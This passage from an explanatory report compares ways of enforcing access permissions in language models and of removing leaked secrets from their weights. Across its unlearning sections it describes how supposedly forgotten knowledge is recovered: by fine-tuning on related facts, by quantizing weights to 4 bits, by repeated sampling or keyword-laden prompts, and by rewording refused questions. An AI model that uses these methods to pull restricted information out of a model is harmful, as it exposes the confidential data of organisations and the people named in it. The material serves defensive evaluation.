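For authorised users, the model's accuracy on WMDP stayed within about two percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, which the researchers divided into 57 subjects with a permission for each, it fell by 3 to 10 percentage points. This drop includes both wrong refusals and wrong answers.

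Li and colleagues also reran SudoLM on WMDP, and it answered 79% to 100% of the questions from users with the wrong permission. This is partly because SudoLM has two access levels, so it cannot easily distinguish a chemist from a biologist. But they describe SudoLM as relying on permission labels in the prompt, whereas the original relies on a secret key, so the result may be weak evidence of how the original performs.

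Their comparison with PermLLM's separate adapters is also unfair, because they count it against PermLLM that users without permission still got many right answers. Those answers came from the public model or from an adapter trained on another subject, so nothing leaked from the closed training data. The comparison does show that separation is the wrong way to hide knowledge that the public model already has.

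### Steering the model's activations

When a model processes a question, each of its layers produces numbers called activations, which later layers use to build the answer. Two methods from largely the same team in China change these activations while the model is running, without changing its weights.

The first is AAAC, the method in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2026). Engineers run sample questions for each department through the model and average the activations, which gives one "anchor" per department. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software adjusts the activations h:

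new h = h + α(c − h) − β × the sum of (c′ − h) over all closed departments

Here c is the anchor for the user's own department and c′ the anchor for one the user cannot access. The first term pulls the activations towards permitted material and the second pushes them away from the rest. The researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02, so the pull is weighted much more heavily than the push.

With AAAC, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B had violation rates of 0.5% to 0.9% on invented questions for five departments, such as HR and Finance, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the rules were only stated in the prompt. But this rate measures how often restricted terms appear in the output, not how many questions led to a leak, and it would miss a paraphrase. Even models with no rules scored only 2.5% to 4.7%, which leaves little room to show an improvement. AAAC made answers 10% to 25% slower. It also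 treats each question separately, so it does not track what a user has pieced together over a conversation.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) trains the adjustment instead of calculating it from averages. The researchers found that changing a user's permissions shifts the activations mostly in a few directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the shift. PERMIT therefore learns a small correction for each permission level within those directions, which adds less than 0.002% to the number of weights.

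Their test used hospital records with four roles and four permission levels for each role. These are the shares of answers that disclosed something beyond the user's level:

| Model | No control | Rules stated in the prompt | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.0% | 42.2% | 2.5% |

The quality of permitted answers barely fell on Llama and rose slightly on Qwen. These results are impressive for such a small change, but the secrets were in records supplied with the question, not in the weights. If a record has clearly marked fields, ordinary software could remove the restricted ones before the model reads it. Permit is more useful for free text that mixes permitted and restricted details. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and say that Permit strengthens existing access control but does not replace it.

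The AAAC paper argues that restricted knowledge is too entangled with a model's general abilities to separate cleanly. This is a good argument against removing that knowledge from a trained model, but a much weaker one against adapters, which are separate from the start.

### Database questions under role-based rules

Most of these tests use simple labels, such as a department or a subject, while real access rules can run to many pages. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models to answer according to a user's role, partly on invented office scenarios. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests are small and simplified, and that a model may seem to respect permissions until it has to apply detailed rules.

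They therefore used databases, where software can work out the right decision for every question. They used two public collections, Spider with 153 databases and BIRD with 80, and defined four roles for each database. The first role may read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns of each table, and the fourth very little. A model receives a question in plain English and must either write a database query that answers it or refuse.

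Klisura and colleagues compared three methods. In direct prompting, one model reads the rules and decides. In the two-step check, one model writes the query without seeing the rules, and a second compares the query with them. In fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of permitted and forbidden questions. These error rates follow from the published precision and recall, without worked examples in the prompts:

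| Method | Spider: forbidden questions not refused | Spider: refusals that were wrong | BIRD: forbidden questions not refused | BIRD: refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 29.2% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, two-step | 13.8% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 43.9% | 35.8% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| Mistral-7B, checked by GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
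| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on Spider | 7.1% | 6.4% | 19.3% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning worked best on the kind of database the model had trained on, but it did much worse on BIRD, which the model had not seen and which has longer rules. The second model in the two-step check helped on both. In one example, a user who could see employees' names and departments but not their pay asked for the average salary in each department. The direct model wrote the query, but the checker detected that the query used the salary column and refused the request.

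A stricter checker doesn't solve the problem. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Mistral-7B as the checker of GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider cut the share of forbidden questions that got through from 13.8% to 5.0%, but 48% of the refusals were wrong.

Most mistakes came from questions that were partly allowed, such as those combining an open table with a closed one. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then gave the query anyway. Longer rules also caused more errors. On BIRD, the reported leakage of the two-step check rose from 5.5% with short rules (2,700 characters on average) to 33% with long ones (22,700 on average). The fine-tuned model's leakage rose from 8% to 40%. The figures for long rules are doubtful, because the paper also reports that the two-step check refused 97% of the forbidden questions in that group, which would put leakage at about 3%. Even so, every method clearly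 did worse with medium rules than with short ones.

All these models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. *SudoBench*, a recent benchmark for AI agents, has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the user or setting is authorised in only one of them, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

A database can also enforce its own permissions. If the model writes a forbidden query, the database rejects it and the mistake only wastes time. Klisura and colleagues accept this, but argue that having the model check permissions first saves work. In a simulation of 2,000 requests, an agent that did so needed 2,734 model calls instead of 5,168. They conclude that independent checks remain necessary for sensitive data. When a secret is stored in a model's weights, however, there is no database to reject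 a forbidden answer.

### From error rates to leaked answers

A small error rate can still produce many leaks, because a shared model answers so many questions:

leaks per day = questions per day × share that are unauthorised × false-answer rate

Suppose an organisation's staff ask 50,000 questions a day, and 2% of them, or 1,000, are about something the user isn't allowed to know. Most of these would be innocent, since employees often don't know which subjects are restricted.

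| False-answer rate | Where researchers measured it | Leaks per day | Leaks per year of 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | Chain-of-Authorization, wrong permission | 1.4 | 350 |
| 2.5% | Permit on Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 6,250 |
| 5.5% | Two-step check on BIRD, short rules | 55 | 13,750 |
| 17% | SudoLM on Llama 2 7B | 170 | 42,500 |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods from this table. The rates also come from ordinary questions, and someone deliberately looking for secrets would probably extract more. The system would not flag any of these leaks, because it treated each one as a permitted answer.

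If the model refused 1.9% of the 49,000 legitimate questions, the rate for SudoLM on Llama 2 13B, staff would get 931 wrong refusals a day. Managers would hear about these refusals but not about the leaks, so they would be under pressure to loosen the controls.

Even a model with a perfect test score may leak. GPT-4o with sudoLLM refused all the unauthorised questions in a medical test of 500, but a model with a true error rate of 0.6% would also pass such a test about 5% of the time (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An error rate of 0.6% would mean six leaks a day in this organisation. To rule out rates above 0.01% with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 questions without a mistake, and the questions would have to resemble those that staff ask.

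### Behaviour or separation

The main objection to a shared model is that training it to refuse doesn't remove the secrets from its weights. Anyone who obtains the weights also obtains the secrets. An engineer who fine-tunes the model for another purpose may obtain them too, because later training can weaken refusals. The weights therefore keep their full high-water-mark label. This is why Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft reject probabilistic defences, and why Jayaraman and colleagues built PermLLM from separate adapters.

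Refusals also cover only questions that the model recognises as restricted. Suppose a sales clerk asks whether to offer the supplier Northfield a five-year contract, and the model has learned from a merger plan that the company is about to buy Northfield. The model might advise the clerk to wait. Neither the question nor the advice mentions the merger, but the advice depends on a document closed to the clerk, so it violates non-interference. None of the tests above measures this kind of leak.

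Defenders of a shared model can reply that organisations already accept some leaks from wrong permissions, mislabelled documents and indiscreet staff, and could accept a model that adds only a few more. Strict separation, meanwhile, gives some people a weaker model or none and can hide connections between compartments. Missing a connection that warned of an attack could do more harm than a leak.

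The reply is right about the costs, but it understates the difference between errors in the permissions and errors made by the model. A shared model depends on correct permissions just as separate adapters do, so its own errors add to the organisation's existing ones. The model's errors are also harder to find. An auditor can read an access control list and see who was wrongly given access, but a model may refuse a question a hundred times and then answer it when someone words it differently.

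A shared model makes most sense when the knowledge is restricted but not secret. A health service may want only clinicians to get detailed advice on doses, or a school may want to keep some subjects from younger pupils. This information is publicly available, so occasionally answering an unauthorised user reveals little. Training separate models would not help, because the public training data already contains the information. A company might also accept the risk for internal material of low value, such as old sales figures, if all the users are employees and a leak would be no worse than embarrassing.

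The case for separation is stronger where one leak does lasting harm. If staff without permission ask about an informant once a day, and the model wrongly answers 0.14% of the time, the chance of at least one leak in a year of 250 working days is about 30% (1 − 0.9986²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.30). The same applies to merger plans, medical records and anything else that users have a motive to look for.

An organisation can also combine the two approaches by training a separate adapter on each department's data and teaching each adapter to withhold details that some members of the department don't need. A failed refusal could then expose a document only to colleagues in the same department. This would still break the strict rule for anyone who isn't allowed to read all of their department's documents, so the most sensitive files would have to be kept out of the adapter's training data and provided through retrieval.

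## Removing a secret after a model has learned it

Even if an organisation divides its documents among models carefully, a wrong label or access list may eventually put a secret into one model's training data, and nobody may notice until the model is in use. Administrators then have to deal with the secret in the model's weights as well as in the original file.

### Spills on ordinary computers

Governments have long had procedures for spills of classified information. The *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008), from the US Committee on National Security Systems, sets the minimum response. It covers commercial and private computers as well as the government's own, according to The IT Law Wiki.

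The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the main steps in a security control called *IR-9 Information Spillage Response*:

1. Identify the information that spilled.
2. Alert the responsible staff through a channel that the spill has not touched.
3. Isolate the contaminated system.
4. Erase the information from it.
5. Find any other systems that the information may have reached.

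People who clean up a spill may see the secret, so the Environmental Protection Agency's procedure (2015) requires them to hold a clearance at least as high as the spilled information's classification level. DISA's *Leaks and Spillage Job Aid* tells senior leaders to preserve evidence for investigators and reminds them that leaked information is still classified.

To erase the data, agencies can follow *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current edition of NIST's advice on wiping storage devices. NIST defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover it. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's summary of the three methods, "clear" overwrites the storage that a user can reach, "purge" protects against laboratory techniques, and "destroy" means shredding or burning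 the device. Erasing the key to an encrypted drive is one way to purge it.

All of this works because each copy of a file is stored on a particular device. Once staff have found every copy and wiped or shredded those devices, the secret is gone from the agency's computers.

### The same spill in a model's weights

Suppose engineers on an unclassified network fine-tune a model on 20,000 documents and later learn that one of them is Secret. By the high-water mark, the weights are now a Secret file on an unclassified network, so the model is a spill. The engineers can switch off the model, delete the document from the training folder, and wipe the whole weights file. But they can't wipe only that document's part of the weights, because training on each document adjusted the same numbers.

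Finding the copies is harder too, because other files made from the model may also contain the secret:

| File | How the secret could have reached it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints, which are copies saved during training | They contain the weights as they stood after the model trained on the report |
| Compressed versions for cheaper computers | They contain the same weights in a rougher form |
| Later fine-tunes | They start from the contaminated weights |
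| Models trained on the first one's outputs | They imitate answers that may depend on the report |
| Saved conversations | They may quote or paraphrase the report |

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, often to make a smaller, cheaper model. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students memorised less of the training text than models trained on it directly. But it also cites a 2025 study of machine translation by Dankers and Raunak, in which students typically inherited what their teachers had memorised. According to *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026), a student can even pick up knowledge of subjects missing from its own training data, though it often loses this knowledge when it later learns from other teachers. Distillation probably reduces how much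 of a secret is retained, but developers can't safely assume that it removes the secret entirely.

A developer that has published a model's weights has no practical way to recall them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a warning from the International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back every copy of a model that the public has downloaded. An organisation that keeps its models on its own servers is in a much better position, provided it has recorded which models came from which.

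### Exact unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Exact unlearning requires the result to match a model retrained without the data. Because training involves random choices, two honest training runs rarely give identical weights, so the match has to be between probabilities. For a training collection D, documents F to be forgotten and any set S of possible models:

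Pr[unlearning F after training on D gives a model in S] = Pr[training on D without F gives a model in S]

Approximate unlearning only requires the two to be similar, and researchers usually check this by comparing what the models write.

The type of unlearning determines whether an official can lower a model's label. After exact unlearning, the weights carry no information about F beyond what the remaining documents contain, so an official could label them as if F had never been in the collection. Approximate unlearning may leave a trace of F of unknown size.

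The simplest exact method is to retrain the model without F. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call exact unlearning impractical for large language models because of their scale. That is true of a model trained from scratch on trillions of tokens, but most organisations only fine-tune. If a company fine-tunes a public model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and makes three passes over 50 million tokens of its own, the fine-tuning covers 150 million tokens, or 0.001% of the original amount. The company can go back to the public model and repeat the fine-tuning without F, provided it has kept the clean starting model and an accurate list of the training documents.

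### Sharded training

When full retraining is too expensive, engineers can prepare for removal in advance. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known method, SISA, in 2021. The letters stand for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Engineers split the training documents into separate groups called shards.
2. They train one model on each shard, in isolation from the others.
3. Within each shard they add the documents in slices and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
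4. When someone uses the system, software combines the answers of all the models, for example by a vote.

For example, engineers might train ten models, each on an equal shard of the data, with each shard divided into five slices that take the same amount of training. If a secret turns up in one document, nine of the models were not trained on it and can stay as they are. Without slices, the engineers would retrain the tenth model from the beginning, repeating 10% of all the training. With slices, they can return to the last checkpoint from before the document. If the document was in the fourth slice, they repeat the fourth and fifth slices, which is two fifths of one shard, or 4% of all the training. The average over all five positions is 6%. They must also destroy the old checkpoints saved at the end of the fourth and fifth slices, because those contain the secret too.

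The saving depends on the secret being in one place. If documents that mention it are scattered at random over the ten shards, the average number of shards to retrain is 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) for k documents:

| Documents containing the secret | Shards to retrain, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 8.8 |

Engineers would therefore have to repeat most of the training to remove the name of a source who appears in twenty reports. They could avoid this by putting related documents in the same shard. If they sort the documents by access rule, the shards become much like FlexOlmo's experts or a set of adapters, which an operator can drop without retraining anything else.

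Even if nobody ever asks for a removal, each of SISA's ten models learns from only a tenth of the documents, so, like separate experts, the models may miss connections between shards. SISA also has to be in place before training, so it can't remove a secret from an ordinary model that has already learned it.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little more, with two aims that pull against each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual formula. The software looks for weights that minimise:

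forgetting loss + α × retaining loss

The forgetting loss is high while the model can still reproduce the unwanted data. The retaining loss is high if the model gets worse at everything else, and α sets the balance between the two losses. Gradient ascent, the simplest version, runs ordinary training backwards on the unwanted text, so each step makes the correct next word less likely. Another common method, RMU, scrambles the model's activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject.

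Without the retaining loss, gradient ascent ruins the model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced the model's scores to zero on both the unwanted books and related material that the model was supposed to keep. Engineers therefore make small changes, which often hide knowledge without removing it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with an example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and the training documents had said so. If unlearning has really removed the date, the final weights should not be predictably different in the two cases. In their notation, where Y is the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method, the mutual information must be zero:

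I(U(θ), Y) = 0

This is close to non-interference, since in both definitions a change to the closed information must leave no mark on what remains.

### Retraining on related facts

To test for hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger chose facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied an unlearning method to all of them, then retrained the model on four fifths and asked it about the remaining fifth. If the unlearning had removed those facts, training on the others could not have brought them back.

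Fine-tuning the model on some of the unlearned facts brought back others. For knowledge from the model's original training, it recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model would have had without unlearning. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, at settings that preserved the model's other abilities. An attacker who knows some of an agency's secrets and can fine-tune its model might recover others in the same way.

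Information added by fine-tuning was easier to remove, and this result matters more for a company that has fine-tuned a public model on its own files. Deeb and Roger trained a model on random birth years for invented people and then tried to remove them with unlearning methods. After two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. A model that had never been trained on the birth years reached 31% on the same multiple-choice questions, so those two methods can have left very little of the information. With the third method, RMU, the recovery rate was still high.

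This was only one dataset, and a second experiment was less encouraging. Deeb and Roger taught the birth years to one half of a model's layers and applied unlearning only to the other half, so they knew the information was still there. Accuracy on the unwanted birth years fell to 35%, but retraining raised it to 83%. A low score straight after unlearning therefore does not show whether the model has lost a fact or still holds it but fails to produce it.

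### Rounding the weights

Zhang and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge without any training, by rounding the model's weights to fewer digits (quantization). Operators often do this so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

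The explanation is simple arithmetic. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the allowed values are 25 apart, while 8-bit values are about 1.56 apart. Suppose unlearning changes one weight from 30 to 27:

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 30 | 27 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 29.7 | 26.6 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 25 | 25 |

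Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits erases the change made to remove the secret, leaving a model nearly the same as a rounded copy of the original. Most changes survive rounding to 8 bits, which Zhang and colleagues found had little effect.

They also tried larger changes, limited to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With one method, this cut the 4-bit model's score for reproducing the *Harry Potter* books from 66 to 0. With another, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35 to 0.2. An administrator who compresses an "unlearned" model to save money could accidentally bring a secret back, so testers need to examine every version that people will use.

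### Asking again

Ordinary employees can't retrain or compress a model, but they can repeat a question. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, point out that most tests of unlearning look only at the model's single most likely answer, while real systems choose words partly at random. Their measure takes k answers to the same question, scores each from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals, and uses the worst:

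leak@k = the expected value of max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)

For almost all the existing methods tested, leakage rose sharply with k, the number of attempts. In one example, the model had to forget a news article about a Polish bus route whose number changed from 666 to 669. After each of three unlearning methods, the model's most likely answer was irrelevant, but 669 appeared at least once in 64 attempts. A model retrained without the article also produced 669 at least once in 64 attempts. Some apparent leaks are therefore lucky guesses, and a fair test has to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one.

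Reisizadeh and colleagues then used the leaks to improve the unlearning. In each round, they question the model repeatedly, pick out the most revealing answers and add them to the material to be forgotten. On questions about fictitious authors, the resulting model leaked almost nothing in 128 attempts. On news articles, the method did better than competing methods for most values of k, but some leakage remained.

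*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered about twice as much knowledge by emphasising the right keywords in the prompt as by sampling random answers. Someone who already suspects part of a secret would know which keywords to try.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has really lost that knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave practically the same answers, even on Korean. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, which showed that its weights still held much of the language even though its answers had given no sign of it.

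A new model with random weights, trained in the same way to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The researchers concluded that the hidden knowledge remained in the old weights, and that distilling a model into new weights could leave it behind. They confirmed this by applying standard unlearning methods to a model and then distilling it into a new one. The new model relearned the unwanted data much more slowly than the model it was distilled from, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never trained on that data.

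Distilling into an entirely new model costs a lot, so they also tried damaging the old weights and repairing them:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 replaces them with random ones. In between, more damage makes relearning slower but requires more repair. At its strongest setting, the method, called UNDO, was as resistant to relearning as full retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

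These results came from small models trained to forget Korean or multiplication. On Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion weights, UNDO made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn, but it lowered the score on a general test by 4.88% and was not clearly better than other methods. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text. Distillation also needs a good teacher. *DUET* (2026) reports that a student distilled from a model damaged by gradient ascent forgot poorly and lost much of its general knowledge.

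A more basic objection for access control is that the student learns from the answers of a teacher that learned from the secret. However slowly the student relearns Korean, there is no proof that those answers carried no trace of a particular report. Distillation is the most promising way to make approximate unlearning last, but it does not justify lowering a label.

### Leaving a subject out before training

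O'Brien and colleagues tested the alternative of keeping the unwanted material out of the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A program first searched for suspicious terms. In one version, it removed every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the collection. In another, a small language model rechecked some of these documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

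The filtered models resisted learning the missing subject even when the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text about it, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In this study, even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid such safeguards, while the filtered models still lacked the missing knowledge.

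Rathi and Radford (2026) refined the filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. They cite GPT-2, which picked up basic French from scraps quoted in English pages. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, filtering tokens reduced medical ability to what an unfiltered model could reach with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth for filtering documents.

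Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, handle documents that a filter misses by reserving a small group of weights for the unwanted subject. Documents known to concern that subject can change only those weights, which the engineers set to zero after training. As training proceeds, unlabelled documents on the subject come to change mostly the reserved weights too. This would help an agency with many mislabelled files, but the separation isn't strict, because unlabelled documents update both groups of weights and the unwanted material can still influence those that remain.

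In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them for a step of gradient ascent after every 50 steps of ordinary training. This table shows how much text on the removed subject it took to bring a model back to the level of an unfiltered one:

| Method | Biology, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.03 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) |
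|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens | 0.15 million (on an already filtered model) |
| Filtering documents | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | Not tested | 0.23 million |
| Reserved weights | 92 million | Not tested |
| Suppression during training | Not tested | 2.09 million |

The two columns come from different tests and can't be compared. In the second test, the fine-tuning text and the test text both came from the medical archive PubMed, so a model may have closed much of the gap by learning how medical papers are written. Still, 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, and the result shows that filtering does not always leave a lasting gap.

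These studies examine how hard it is to reteach a model a subject, because they deal with published weights and with dangerous skills that anyone can look up. For a secret document, what matters is whether the weights hold anything that an attacker doesn't already have, since an attacker who has the text needed to reteach the secret has no use for the model. A document that was never in the training data can't have left anything in the weights. By this standard, Glarou and Jaggi's method would be a step backwards, because it trains the model on the forbidden documents, even if only to push it away from them. The weights then depend on those documents and would take their label.

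Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using information supplied in its input. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the input, the filtered models used it about as well as an unfiltered model. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on the unwanted subject, could prevent this, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. This is a serious weakness for a company that publishes its weights, because users can attach any search tool they like. But it is useful to an organisation with secrets, because retrieval depends on the model being able to use passages about material it was not trained on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could let only trusted users reach a database of sensitive material.

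### Orders to delete models

Regulators have already had to decide what to do about models trained on data that the developer had no right to use. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology. The order required it to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos, as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

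The FTC has used the same remedy since. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had collected illegally from children. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face recognition system and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies that held them to do the same. The instruction to outside companies addresses the problem of copies, but only if Rite Aid knows who has them.

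These cases concerned consumers' privacy, so they set no rule for an employer whose model has learned a file from the wrong department. But they do show that a model can be treated as a product of its training data, and that its owner may have to give up both. In each case the remedy was to delete the model rather than prove that it had forgotten the data. Such an order would be far more expensive for a company whose only large language model was trained on the disputed data than for one that could delete an adapter.

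### Choices after a leak

An organisation that finds a secret in a model should first take the model offline, because each new answer could spread the secret further. It then has several ways to proceed:

| Choice | When it makes sense | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the model's label | A network at the higher level exists, and people there can use the model | The secret, now on a system allowed to hold it |
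| Restrict its users | Enough of them may read the document | The secret, among people entitled to it |
| Drop a module | Only one expert or adapter trained on the document | Nothing, if no other part learned from it |
| Retrain without the document | The clean starting model and the other training documents are available | Nothing in the new model |
| Destroy the model | Nobody may use it, or a regulator orders it | Nothing, if staff find every copy |

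Restricting who can use the model is the quickest remedy and is often enough. If the merger plan gets into a model meant for Legal, Finance and Sales, the company can withdraw the model from Sales the same day, as it would after a change in permissions, and train a replacement without the plan. A government agency can similarly raise the model's label and move it to a Secret network, but staff must still wipe the original weights, the checkpoints and everything derived from them from the unclassified network.

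Approximate unlearning can be useful while a replacement model is being trained. Suppose the directors let Sales keep the old model for a week because a big contract depends on it. Unlearning the merger plan would make a casual disclosure less likely, and the company might accept the remaining risk, but doing the same with an informant's name would be reckless.

Retraining has no effect on answers people have already received. Investigators would have to search the saved conversations for answers that drew on the secret, including paraphrases of it. Where possible, the organisation should also make the secret useless, for example by changing a password or moving a meeting. If investigators need the contaminated model as evidence, they can keep one copy offline, labelled and stored in the same way as the document that contained the secret.
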